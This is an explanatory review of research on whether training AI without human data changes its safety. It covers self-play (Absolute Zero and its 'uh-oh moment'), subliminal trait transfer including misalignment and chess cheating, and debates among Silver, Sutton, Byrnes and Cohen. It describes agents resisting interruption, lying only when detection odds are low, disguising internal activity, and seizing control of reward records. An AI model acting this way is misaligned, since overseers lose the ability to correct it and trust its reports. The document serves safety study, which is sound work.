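*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) tested whether models trained directly with reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals than models trained on human feedback. This comparison can isolate the effect of reward only if the models are otherwise alike. A model trained with more reinforcement learning may also plan better, and so find more useful shortcuts whatever its goals. Both groups also start from human text, and human feedback is itself a kind of reward, so neither group shows how a model would behave without human text or without reward.

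A cleaner experiment would vary both the training text and the reward. Researchers could take Tice and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models and train copies of each with reinforcement learning on long tasks that someone sometimes interrupts. Half of the copies of each model would lose their reward when interrupted, and the other half would receive full credit for the work done so far. If copies of both models resisted interruptions that lost them reward, it would be hard to attribute the resistance to stories about AI. If only the unfiltered copies that lost reward resisted, the text would have supplied an idea that reward then strengthened, and changing either the text or the reward could prevent the behaviour.

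## Does training on AI-generated data remove the human inheritance?

If human writing gives language models some of their bad habits, developers could try training them on AI-generated data instead. Developers describe at least three practices as training without human data, and these remove very different amounts of human influence. In reinforcement learning on self-made tasks, a model practises on problems it invented, but it has usually trained on human text first. A model can also train on another model's output, which may pass on human influence. Training from scratch on procedural data, as with the Prior-Fitted Language Model, avoids both sources of human influence.

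Even methods that train a model on its own output vary in how much human data they use. *LongZero* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. Some keep human-written questions but remove the answers, for example by rewarding the model for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. Others remove the questions too.

### A model that sets its own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed both the questions and the answers. Their system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, is a single language model that invents programming puzzles and solves them:

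1. The model reads a few of its earlier puzzles and writes a new Python program with an input. For one type of puzzle, it writes new inputs for an existing program instead.
2. A program executor runs the code and records the output. It rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different outputs when run twice.
3. The model tries to solve the puzzle with one part missing. It has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.
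4. The executor checks the answer, and training reinforces both good puzzles and correct solutions.

If *s* is the share of attempts that solve a puzzle, the reward for proposing it is

0 if *s* = 0 or *s* = 1, and 1 − *s* otherwise

A puzzle that the model solves in one of eight attempts earns a reward of 0.875, while one that it always or never solves earns nothing. The model therefore gains most from puzzles that it can barely solve. The researchers started it with one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

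The best 7-billion-parameter version raised its average score on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although it had practised only on code. Its final average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 problems that people had selected.

The "zero" in the name refers only to the puzzles. Every version started from a model already trained on a huge amount of human text and code, and the results depended heavily on that starting model. Self-play added 13.2 points to a 14-billion-parameter model, 5.7 to a 3-billion-parameter one and only 3.2 to Llama-3.1-8B, an older model from Meta. In one test, the researchers trained the model only to solve puzzles, not to propose them. Its average score was just 1.4 points lower than with training on both, so the model could already write useful puzzles before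 self-play.

Some of the inheritance is easy to see, such as the model's Chinese, which it can't have learned from a program executor. In one solution that Zhao and colleagues print, the model interrupts an English explanation with a remark in Chinese about avoiding duplicate pairs.

### The "uh-oh moment"

Zhao and colleagues also noticed several worrying passages in the reasoning of the version based on Llama-3.1-8B. In the one they print, which they call an "uh-oh moment", the model was planning a puzzle and wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

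Although the puzzles contained no human examples, this contempt for people may have come from human text. Llama had already trained on such text, which includes plenty of fiction about machines that look down on humans. The researchers had also asked for a puzzle that demands deep reasoning, to be given to a "test subject" as an "I.Q. test", which is close to asking the model to outsmart someone. The reward may have contributed too, because it favoured puzzles that were hard to solve.

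A single passage isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often Llama wrote such things before self-play, so self-play may not have made them more common. To find out, researchers could give the original Llama the same instructions many times, reword them to leave out the test subject, and then change the reward. If the passages appeared only after self-play, whatever the wording, self-play would be the more likely cause, although it might still have strengthened an attitude that came from text.

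*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) provides broader evidence that this kind of training can make models less safe. The safety scores of two Qwen models fell steadily over 200 steps of training with the Absolute Zero method. Self-play may have weakened caution the models had learned earlier, without giving them hostile aims, because the executor rewards correct answers and never rewards a refusal to do something harmful.

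### Whether self-play goes beyond the starting model

A model that gets better at solving problems may have learned something new, or it may have become more reliable at what it could already do. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tried to tell these apart by varying the number of attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

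1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. With one attempt at each problem, its average chance of success rises from 11% to 45%. With 200 attempts at each, its average chance of succeeding at least once falls from 99% to 59%, because the model has almost stopped producing the solution to the harder problem.

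Chae and colleagues compared Absolute Zero models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, which were trained by self-play, with the models they started from. The self-play models did better when allowed few attempts, and the original models did better when allowed many, although the second difference was not statistically significant. Self-play also made the models' output less varied. The researchers conclude that the original model's abilities limit what self-play can achieve. They support this with a formal argument that training can't reward a solution to which the model gives zero probability, because that solution never appears.

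Taken literally, that argument rules out very little, because a language model normally gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. It is more convincing as a practical point about solutions too rare to turn up during training. Even then, early rounds of training might make the parts of a solution more common, so the whole solution appears later.

Results from other systems are mixed. According to *SPADE* (2026), a successor called R-Zero, which uses separate copies of a model to set and solve problems, stopped improving after a few rounds. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter model, calls the knowledge from earlier training a "rigid upper bound" but also reports that harder problems expanded the model's reasoning. AlphaZero started from random weights and surpassed every human player, so self-play has no such limit in general. Tests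 on two small language models can't show how far larger ones could go. A language model that discovers something new through self-play still keeps the vocabulary, facts and characters it learned from people, unless the training erases them.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

A model trained on another model's output can acquire traits that nobody can see in the data. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in *Nature* in April 2026. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarises their main experiment. They prompted GPT-4.1 to have a favourite animal or tree, such as owls, and had this "teacher" produce data consisting only of numbers. They then trained a "student", another copy of GPT-4.1, on the numbers. When asked for its favourite, the student gave the teacher's choice more than 60% of the time,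 compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite.

Code could carry the preferences too. In another experiment, a student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, according to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that some meaningful references had survived the filtering. Cloud told the magazine that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at picking out the ones associated with a trait.

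The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model, and Cloud and colleagues have a mathematical explanation for this. In a simplified version, teacher and student start with identical weights, and a small training step changes the teacher's weights by Δ. The teacher's outputs then change by about *J*Δ, where *J* is a table of how strongly each weight affects each output. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by

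η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ

where η is a small positive number. Multiplying this by Δ shows whether the two changes point in similar directions:

Δ · (η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the data is about. If Δ increased the teacher's preference for owls, the student's step will tend to increase the student's preference too, or leave it unchanged. If the student started from different weights than the teacher, it would have a different *J*, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

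*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only one step near the shared starting point, while real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training in a small network with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three spare outputs. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student started from the same random weights and learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of handwritten digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing. When the researchers removed the part of each training step that pointed towards better digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student still matched the spare outputs just as well.

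That student had never received an image of a digit, yet it acquired an ability that its teacher had learned from human handwriting. A network can therefore inherit an ability from human data without training on any.

### How much depends on a shared start

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that subliminal learning is much stronger when the teacher and student share a starting point, but that this isn't essential. Working with Pythia and OLMo, two families of small language models, the researchers trained students on number sequences from teachers that preferred a particular animal. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control student, and the typical increase when it did.

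| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after training so long that the students got worse at ordinary text. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between larger OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. The effect between unrelated models may therefore be too weak to matter much when the data is only numbers.

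Even between copies of the same model, the effect can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in only 13% when the prompt was empty. Tang and colleagues found the effect when training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA isn't necessary. But the sensitivity to prompts could still make the effect unreliable in practice.

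More complicated traits can also pass between copies of a model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) altered a teacher's internal activity so that it cheated at chess, for example by overwriting the board. They then trained students on number sequences the teacher generated. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers that had not been made to cheat. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on its numbers answered in French 23.5% of the time when the prompt contained a woman's name and never when it contained a man's.

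Subliminal learning can also pass on traits that didn't begin with people. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, which no human text could describe. A student model partly acquired this skill from the teacher's answers to unrelated questions, with all digits removed. It did so only when it had access to the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next words, not from the words alone.

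Checking data for human content is therefore not enough to show that it is free of human influence. Suppose a developer wanted a model without the tendency to resist shutdown, and trained it on a million arithmetic exercises written by a model that had it. The exercises wouldn't mention machines or death, but if the two models had started from the same weights, the tendency might still pass between them. Nobody has tested this case. In the experiments with animals, the student models had already learned from human text what an owl or a wolf was, so the numbers only had to strengthen a preference, not teach the concept. A program that generates arithmetic exercises at random has no such preferences to pass on.

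### Stories written by language models

AI-written text can carry human traits much more directly than numbers can. TinyStories, which Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li introduced in 2023, is a collection of short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote using words a young child would understand. Models with fewer than ten million parameters can learn to write coherent stories from it. No person wrote the stories these models are trained on, but the stories reflect what GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 learned from human writing about what children want, what frightens them and how a story should end.

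This route doesn't require the models to share a starting point, because a new model can learn what the stories describe just as it would from human text. Removing obvious references to a trait may not keep a new model from learning it. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between different families of models through ordinary prose, even after such filtering.

AI-written text gives developers more control over which human traits a model encounters. They can request a million stories without villains or, as Tice and colleagues did, documents about AI systems that behave well. Training on those documents greatly reduced misaligned choices, but the documents' idea of good behaviour still came from people.

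## Would an AI that learns only from its own experience be safer or more dangerous?

A developer could keep a system from inheriting traits through text by giving it no text written by humans or AI and letting it learn by trial and error. At least one company plans to do this. Ineffable Intelligence, based in London and run by David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, aims to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) through reinforcement learning. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*). The British government has also invested through its Sovereign AI fund, which gives start-ups access to the country's largest AI supercomputers (Sovereign AI, 2026).

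### What the company and its backers have said

Ineffable's backers say its system will learn without any human data. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin explain why the venture capital firm Sequoia invested, and promise "no pre-training, no human data to shortcut the system". They hope the system will rediscover language, science and mathematics for itself. NVIDIA, which is developing the training infrastructure with Ineffable, expects the system to learn from experience "quite distinct from human language and other human data". Silver's explanation is that researchers have largely worked out how to build systems that know what people know, and that the harder problem is to build systems that discover new knowledge.

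People would still influence an AI that learns only from its own experience. Huang and Lin describe an agent in "a world built to teach it", and people would have to build that world and decide what to reward, as they did for the game-playing agents.

The backers give much less detail about safety. Index Ventures' *The Superlearner* reports that the firm questioned Silver closely about governance and long-term plans and was satisfied with his answers, but it doesn't include those answers. None of the announcements from Sequoia, Index Ventures, NVIDIA and Sovereign AI explains how the company would choose rewards, check for deception or keep the ability to shut the system down. Before founding the company, Silver wrote more about these questions in an essay with Richard Sutton, another pioneer of reinforcement learning.

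### The case for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but is unlikely to take it far beyond human ability. New theorems and technologies are missing from existing human data, and developers have used up most of the data that could improve a strong model. Imitation can also pass on people's mistakes. Silver and Sutton point out that an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and that people gave up such ideas by testing them against the world.

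In "Welcome to the Era of Experience," David Silver and Richard Sutton say they want agents to learn continuously over months or years, as animals do, and to find their own ways of reasoning. One of their examples is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work, generated a hundred million more by trial and error, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof shows how much a system can add to the human data it starts with, but it is not an example of learning without such data.

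The history of Go is better evidence, though weaker than Ineffable's investors suggest. Huang and Lin say that removing human games raised AlphaGo's Elo rating from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. But DeepMind changed the network and the learning method at the same time. In 2017 it reported that a version with the new design that still started from human games had a rating of about 4,860, compared with about 5,190 for the one that learned from scratch. Most of the improvement therefore came from the other changes. Human games did seem to hold the program back slightly, but Go is a game in which anyone can simulate millions of matches and the rules determine who has won.

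### Rewards that users can adjust

Outside games, someone has to decide what counts as success. When developers train a language model on human feedback, people usually judge its answers before anyone has acted on them. Silver and Sutton think this prevents a system from finding ideas that the judges would underrate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences. An expert might judge a cake recipe by reading it, whereas a grounded reward would depend on whether the person who ate the cake liked it. Such a reward can still come from people, so a system that learns from experience may still be learning from human data.

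A single measurement makes a poor goal, so Silver and Sutton sketch a reward with two levels:

1. A user states a broad goal, such as "improve my fitness".
2. A neural network converts the goal into a reward based on measurements such as heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps.
3. The agent learns to increase that reward.
4. The user reports how satisfied they are, and the network adjusts how it combines the measurements.

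In a simplified version, the reward is

*R* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

where each *x* is a measurement and each *w* is its weight. The agent changes its behaviour to increase *R*, while a slower process changes the weights to increase the user's satisfaction. A little human feedback could then guide a great deal of independent learning.

Silver and Sutton count this as a safety benefit, because people could correct a bad reward before it did much harm. In their example, if an agent told to make paperclips began to alarm people, their concern would change its reward long before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". In an interview in April 2025, the mathematician Hannah Fry pointed out to Silver that an agent asked to minimise someone's resting heart rate could reduce it to zero. Silver answered that human feedback should help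 prevent this, but didn't claim to have a full solution.

The proposal depends on the agent letting people change its reward. Nobody has tested this with an agent capable enough to understand and prevent the change. In the much simpler off-switch task, one type of agent learned to disable the interruption and another didn't.

Silver and Sutton also expect the real world to slow progress, because even an AI-designed drug needs trials that take time. That delay would protect people less from a system that learns mainly in simulation, which is part of what NVIDIA describes. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents working alone for long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene, and that systems that don't think in human terms may be harder to interpret.

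### Why Byrnes expects indifference and deception

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to align AI that learns the way the brain does, agrees that agents trained this way could become superhuman. But he argues that unless someone invents a new kind of reward, these agents would be indifferent to people and would deceive them whenever deception was useful.

The argument's first premise is that an agent can learn what people do without wanting to do the same. An agent that watches a man queue for ice cream learns that people who queue get ice cream, but it has no reason to queue unless it wants ice cream. Similarly, it could learn that lies hurt people without having any reason to avoid hurting them. Byrnes thinks most people care about others because the brain's reward system includes social drives, such as a wish to be liked. A reward based on step counts and exam results includes no such drives.

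Language models acquire human-like behaviour more directly than agents that learn from reward, because they predict text and produce it in the same way. If people usually apologise at some point in a conversation, a model that has learned to predict the apology will also write one, even if nothing rewards it for being sorry. An agent that learns from reward predicts what others will do and chooses its own actions through separate processes, so it copies people only if it has learned that copying leads to reward. Byrnes therefore treats kindness in a language model as some evidence that the model is kind, but would assume that a powerful agent trained on reward was pretending if it behaved the same way.

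Punishing deception doesn't solve the problem, in Byrnes's view, because a reward based on visible behaviour can only punish the lies that someone detects. Suppose a successful lie earns an agent 5 points and a detected one costs it 20. If the chance of detection is *p*, a lie earns on average

5(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 5 − 25*p*

Suppose an agent gains 5 points for a lie that goes undetected and loses 20 for one that is caught. Lying then gains points on average when the chance of detection is below 20%. If overseers catch 60% of lies, an agent that lies at random loses an average of 10 points per lie and will soon learn to stop. But an agent that can recognise when the chance of detection is only 5% gains an average of 3.75 points from each lie it tells in those cases, so training teaches it to lie only then. Setting traps for the agent may only improve its judgement about when it is safe to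 lie. Byrnes compares such an agent to a prisoner who has been caught and punished for several escape attempts, but would still walk out if the guards were gone and the door was open.

Byrnes has a similar objection to the two-level reward. Choosing among mixtures of a hundred measurements doesn't help if a capable agent would do something terrible to maximise any of them. An agent rewarded for a user's fitness might force the user to exercise, and if developers added a penalty for signs of distress, the agent would benefit from suppressing those signs. Developers can correct such faults as they appear, so their products may keep improving for years, but this stops working once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it.

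This objection depends on how Byrnes interprets a short sketch by Silver and Sutton. They propose a neural network, which could represent much more complicated goals than a weighted sum, and Byrnes has not shown that every such goal is dangerous. But Silver and Sutton have not described a safe one. Byrnes thinks a safe reward probably exists, perhaps one that copies the social drives in the human brain, but that nobody yet understands those drives well enough to copy them.

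### What trained agents show about the prediction

Byrnes's prediction assumes that an agent which cooperates because cooperation usually benefits it will stop when it no longer benefits. Experiments with simple agents give mixed results. The gridworld agents behaved as Byrnes would expect, taking a forbidden shortcut only when their supervisor was away. But other systems kept habits that no longer helped them. The key-collecting agent went on collecting keys it didn't need, and the chess network stayed cautious in positions where caution loses.

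Training can explain the difference. The gridworld agents had practised both with and without the supervisor, but the key-collecting agent had never practised with spare keys. A habit of honesty might likewise persist in an agent that had never got away with a lie. However, Byrnes has in mind agents that keep learning throughout their lives, as Silver and Sutton propose, and such an agent would eventually tell a lie that nobody noticed.

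Byrnes also cites signs of callous behaviour in language models that have had more reinforcement learning, but the evidence here is mixed too. Absolute Zero training lowered the safety scores of two models, whereas OpenAI's models improved on most conversation tests while they practised mathematics and programming without safety training. All these models started from human text, so their results don't show how an agent shaped only by reward would treat people. Nobody has tested the prediction directly, because nobody has yet built an agent that understands people well without learning from human text.

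### Objections to Byrnes

Several critics accept that agents might behave as Byrnes fears, but not that they would do so by default. One argues that training rewards an agent for what it achieves within a limited time, so secretly gathering power would help only if it led to a reward within that time, and current training tasks are usually too short for this. Byrnes replies that a plan can extend beyond the length of training. A ten-year-old, for example, can have a career plan for the next 30 years. The reply is plausible for a system that learns as people do, but the child's brain was also shaped by evolution, which has had far longer than ten years to favour people who plan ahead.

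The same critic objects that overseers only have to be good enough that the agent can't exploit them systematically, and that they could use AI assistants that improve along with it. The critic accuses Byrnes of treating the hostile system as flawless while assuming that every helpful one has weaknesses. In the invented example above, if overseers raised the chance of detection above 20% in every kind of case, honesty would always be the agent's best policy. Byrnes accepts that AI assistants might keep an agent under control, but maintains that the agent would still want to escape if it were certain of success. Even if Byrnes is right about what the agent would want, people might be reasonably safe from it if the critic is right about the overseers.

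Other critics doubt that reinforcement learning produces such clear motives. It might instead leave an agent with habits and aversions that don't form a consistent plan, as seems to be true of many people. Byrnes concedes that training often fails to find the strategy with the highest reward, so the argument isn't a proof.

Byrnes favours rewards based on an agent's internal activity as well as its behaviour, which could penalise a lie that no overseer had noticed. But the agent might learn to disguise its internal activity, and training would then reward the disguise. Byrnes agrees that the pessimistic argument applies to at least some rewards of this kind, including a reward for curiosity.

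Developers may also have to solve much of the problem before such agents become very capable. An agent that cheats on its tests learns to cheat instead of learning the skill, so companies have a commercial reason to prevent cheating. Byrnes expects them to succeed with the kinds of cheating they can see, but hidden kinds would remain.

### Imitation as a safeguard

If Byrnes is right about where language models get their kindness, removing human text would remove a source of safety. Michael Cohen, who studies the risks of advanced reinforcement learning, has made a more formal case for imitation. In 2021, Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda described an imitator that considers several models of a person. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it, and the rest of the time it asks the person what to do. If one model assigns 70% to action A and 30%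 to action B, and another assigns 60% and 40%, the imitator chooses A 60% of the time, chooses B 30% of the time, and asks for help the other 10%.

They proved that if an event would be very unlikely with the person acting, it stays unlikely when the imitator acts, and that the imitator asks for help less and less often. If the person would almost never start a war, neither would the imitator. The proof assumes that one of the models the imitator considers is correct, but developers of real language models can't guarantee this.

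Cohen is much more worried about agents that plan to maximise a reward. In 2022, Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that such an agent can't tell from its data whether its goal is to please the user or to make the computer record that the user is pleased. A capable enough agent would have a reason to test the second possibility by taking control of whatever records the reward. In Silver and Sutton's proposal, the user's satisfaction report would be an obvious target.

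In a less formal version of the argument, often called "alignment by default", a model trained on human writing learns human values because it needs them to predict what people will say. Most writing describes or assumes fairly decent conduct, so a little further training should produce a decent assistant. This fits the persona selection model, in which later training picks the assistant from characters the network can already simulate.

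The main premise is that decent behaviour in familiar situations will carry over to situations no person has been in, such as running thousands of copies of oneself. Developers have tested language models in many unusual scenarios and found both good and bad behaviour, but they can't yet test a system with power nobody has ever held.

Reinforcement learning may also weaken the safeguard. Developers often add a penalty when a model moves away from the text-trained version of itself. If *p* is the probability that the text-trained model gives to an answer and *q* is the new model's probability, each answer costs it on average

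β · Σ *q* log(*q*/*p*)

where the sum is over all possible answers and β sets the strength of the penalty. A model that always gives an answer which the original gave one time in a thousand pays about 6.9β, which may be worth it if the reward is large. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues showed that the penalty can fail even when the original is a good predictor of a trustworthy person. In an unfamiliar situation, the predictor is unsure what the person would do and gives some probability to strange actions, so an agent can choose those actions cheaply. They found some evidence of this in a language model, but consider current systems too weak to show the full effect.

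### What an agent without human text would lack

Models learn bad behaviour as well as good from human text. It includes instructions for fraud, admiring biographies of conquerors and many stories about machines that turn on their makers. In the alignment pretraining experiment, removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices, but adding documents about well-behaved AI systems reduced them much further. That is a reason to choose human text more carefully rather than give it up. The experiment didn't include a model trained without human text, so it can't show which approach would be safer.

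An agent that learned only in a simulated physical world would also lack most of the knowledge it needs to manipulate people. To blackmail an engineer, it would have to know that engineers have secrets, that exposure would hurt them, and how to word a threat. A language model knows all this before it talks to any user. An agent's ignorance of people could therefore make it safer, provided it doesn't learn about them in some other way.

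In Silver and Sutton's own examples, this protection would be temporary. A fitness agent would observe one person's sleep, activity and moods for months, and its reward would depend on what that person reported. It would have both the data and the incentive to learn what makes people say they are satisfied. The Stratego agent DeepNash learned to mislead opponents without any explicit model of their beliefs, although it needed a huge number of games. Nobody has measured how much contact with people an agent would need before it could manipulate them. Developers might speed up its learning by letting it practise on simulated users, but if language models played those users, the agent would indirectly pick up much of what those models learned from human text.

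The protection would last longer for an agent that worked only on something like the design of new materials and never dealt with the public. But ignorance of people is also dangerous. An agent rewarded for reducing a building's energy use might switch off the ventilation, because nothing in its experience had shown that the people inside need fresh air. A language model would know this from its training, even if it didn't always act on it. The designers of an agent without human text would have to anticipate every such harm and include it in the reward or the simulation. Until the agent learned a language they shared, they couldn't simply tell it to keep everyone safe.
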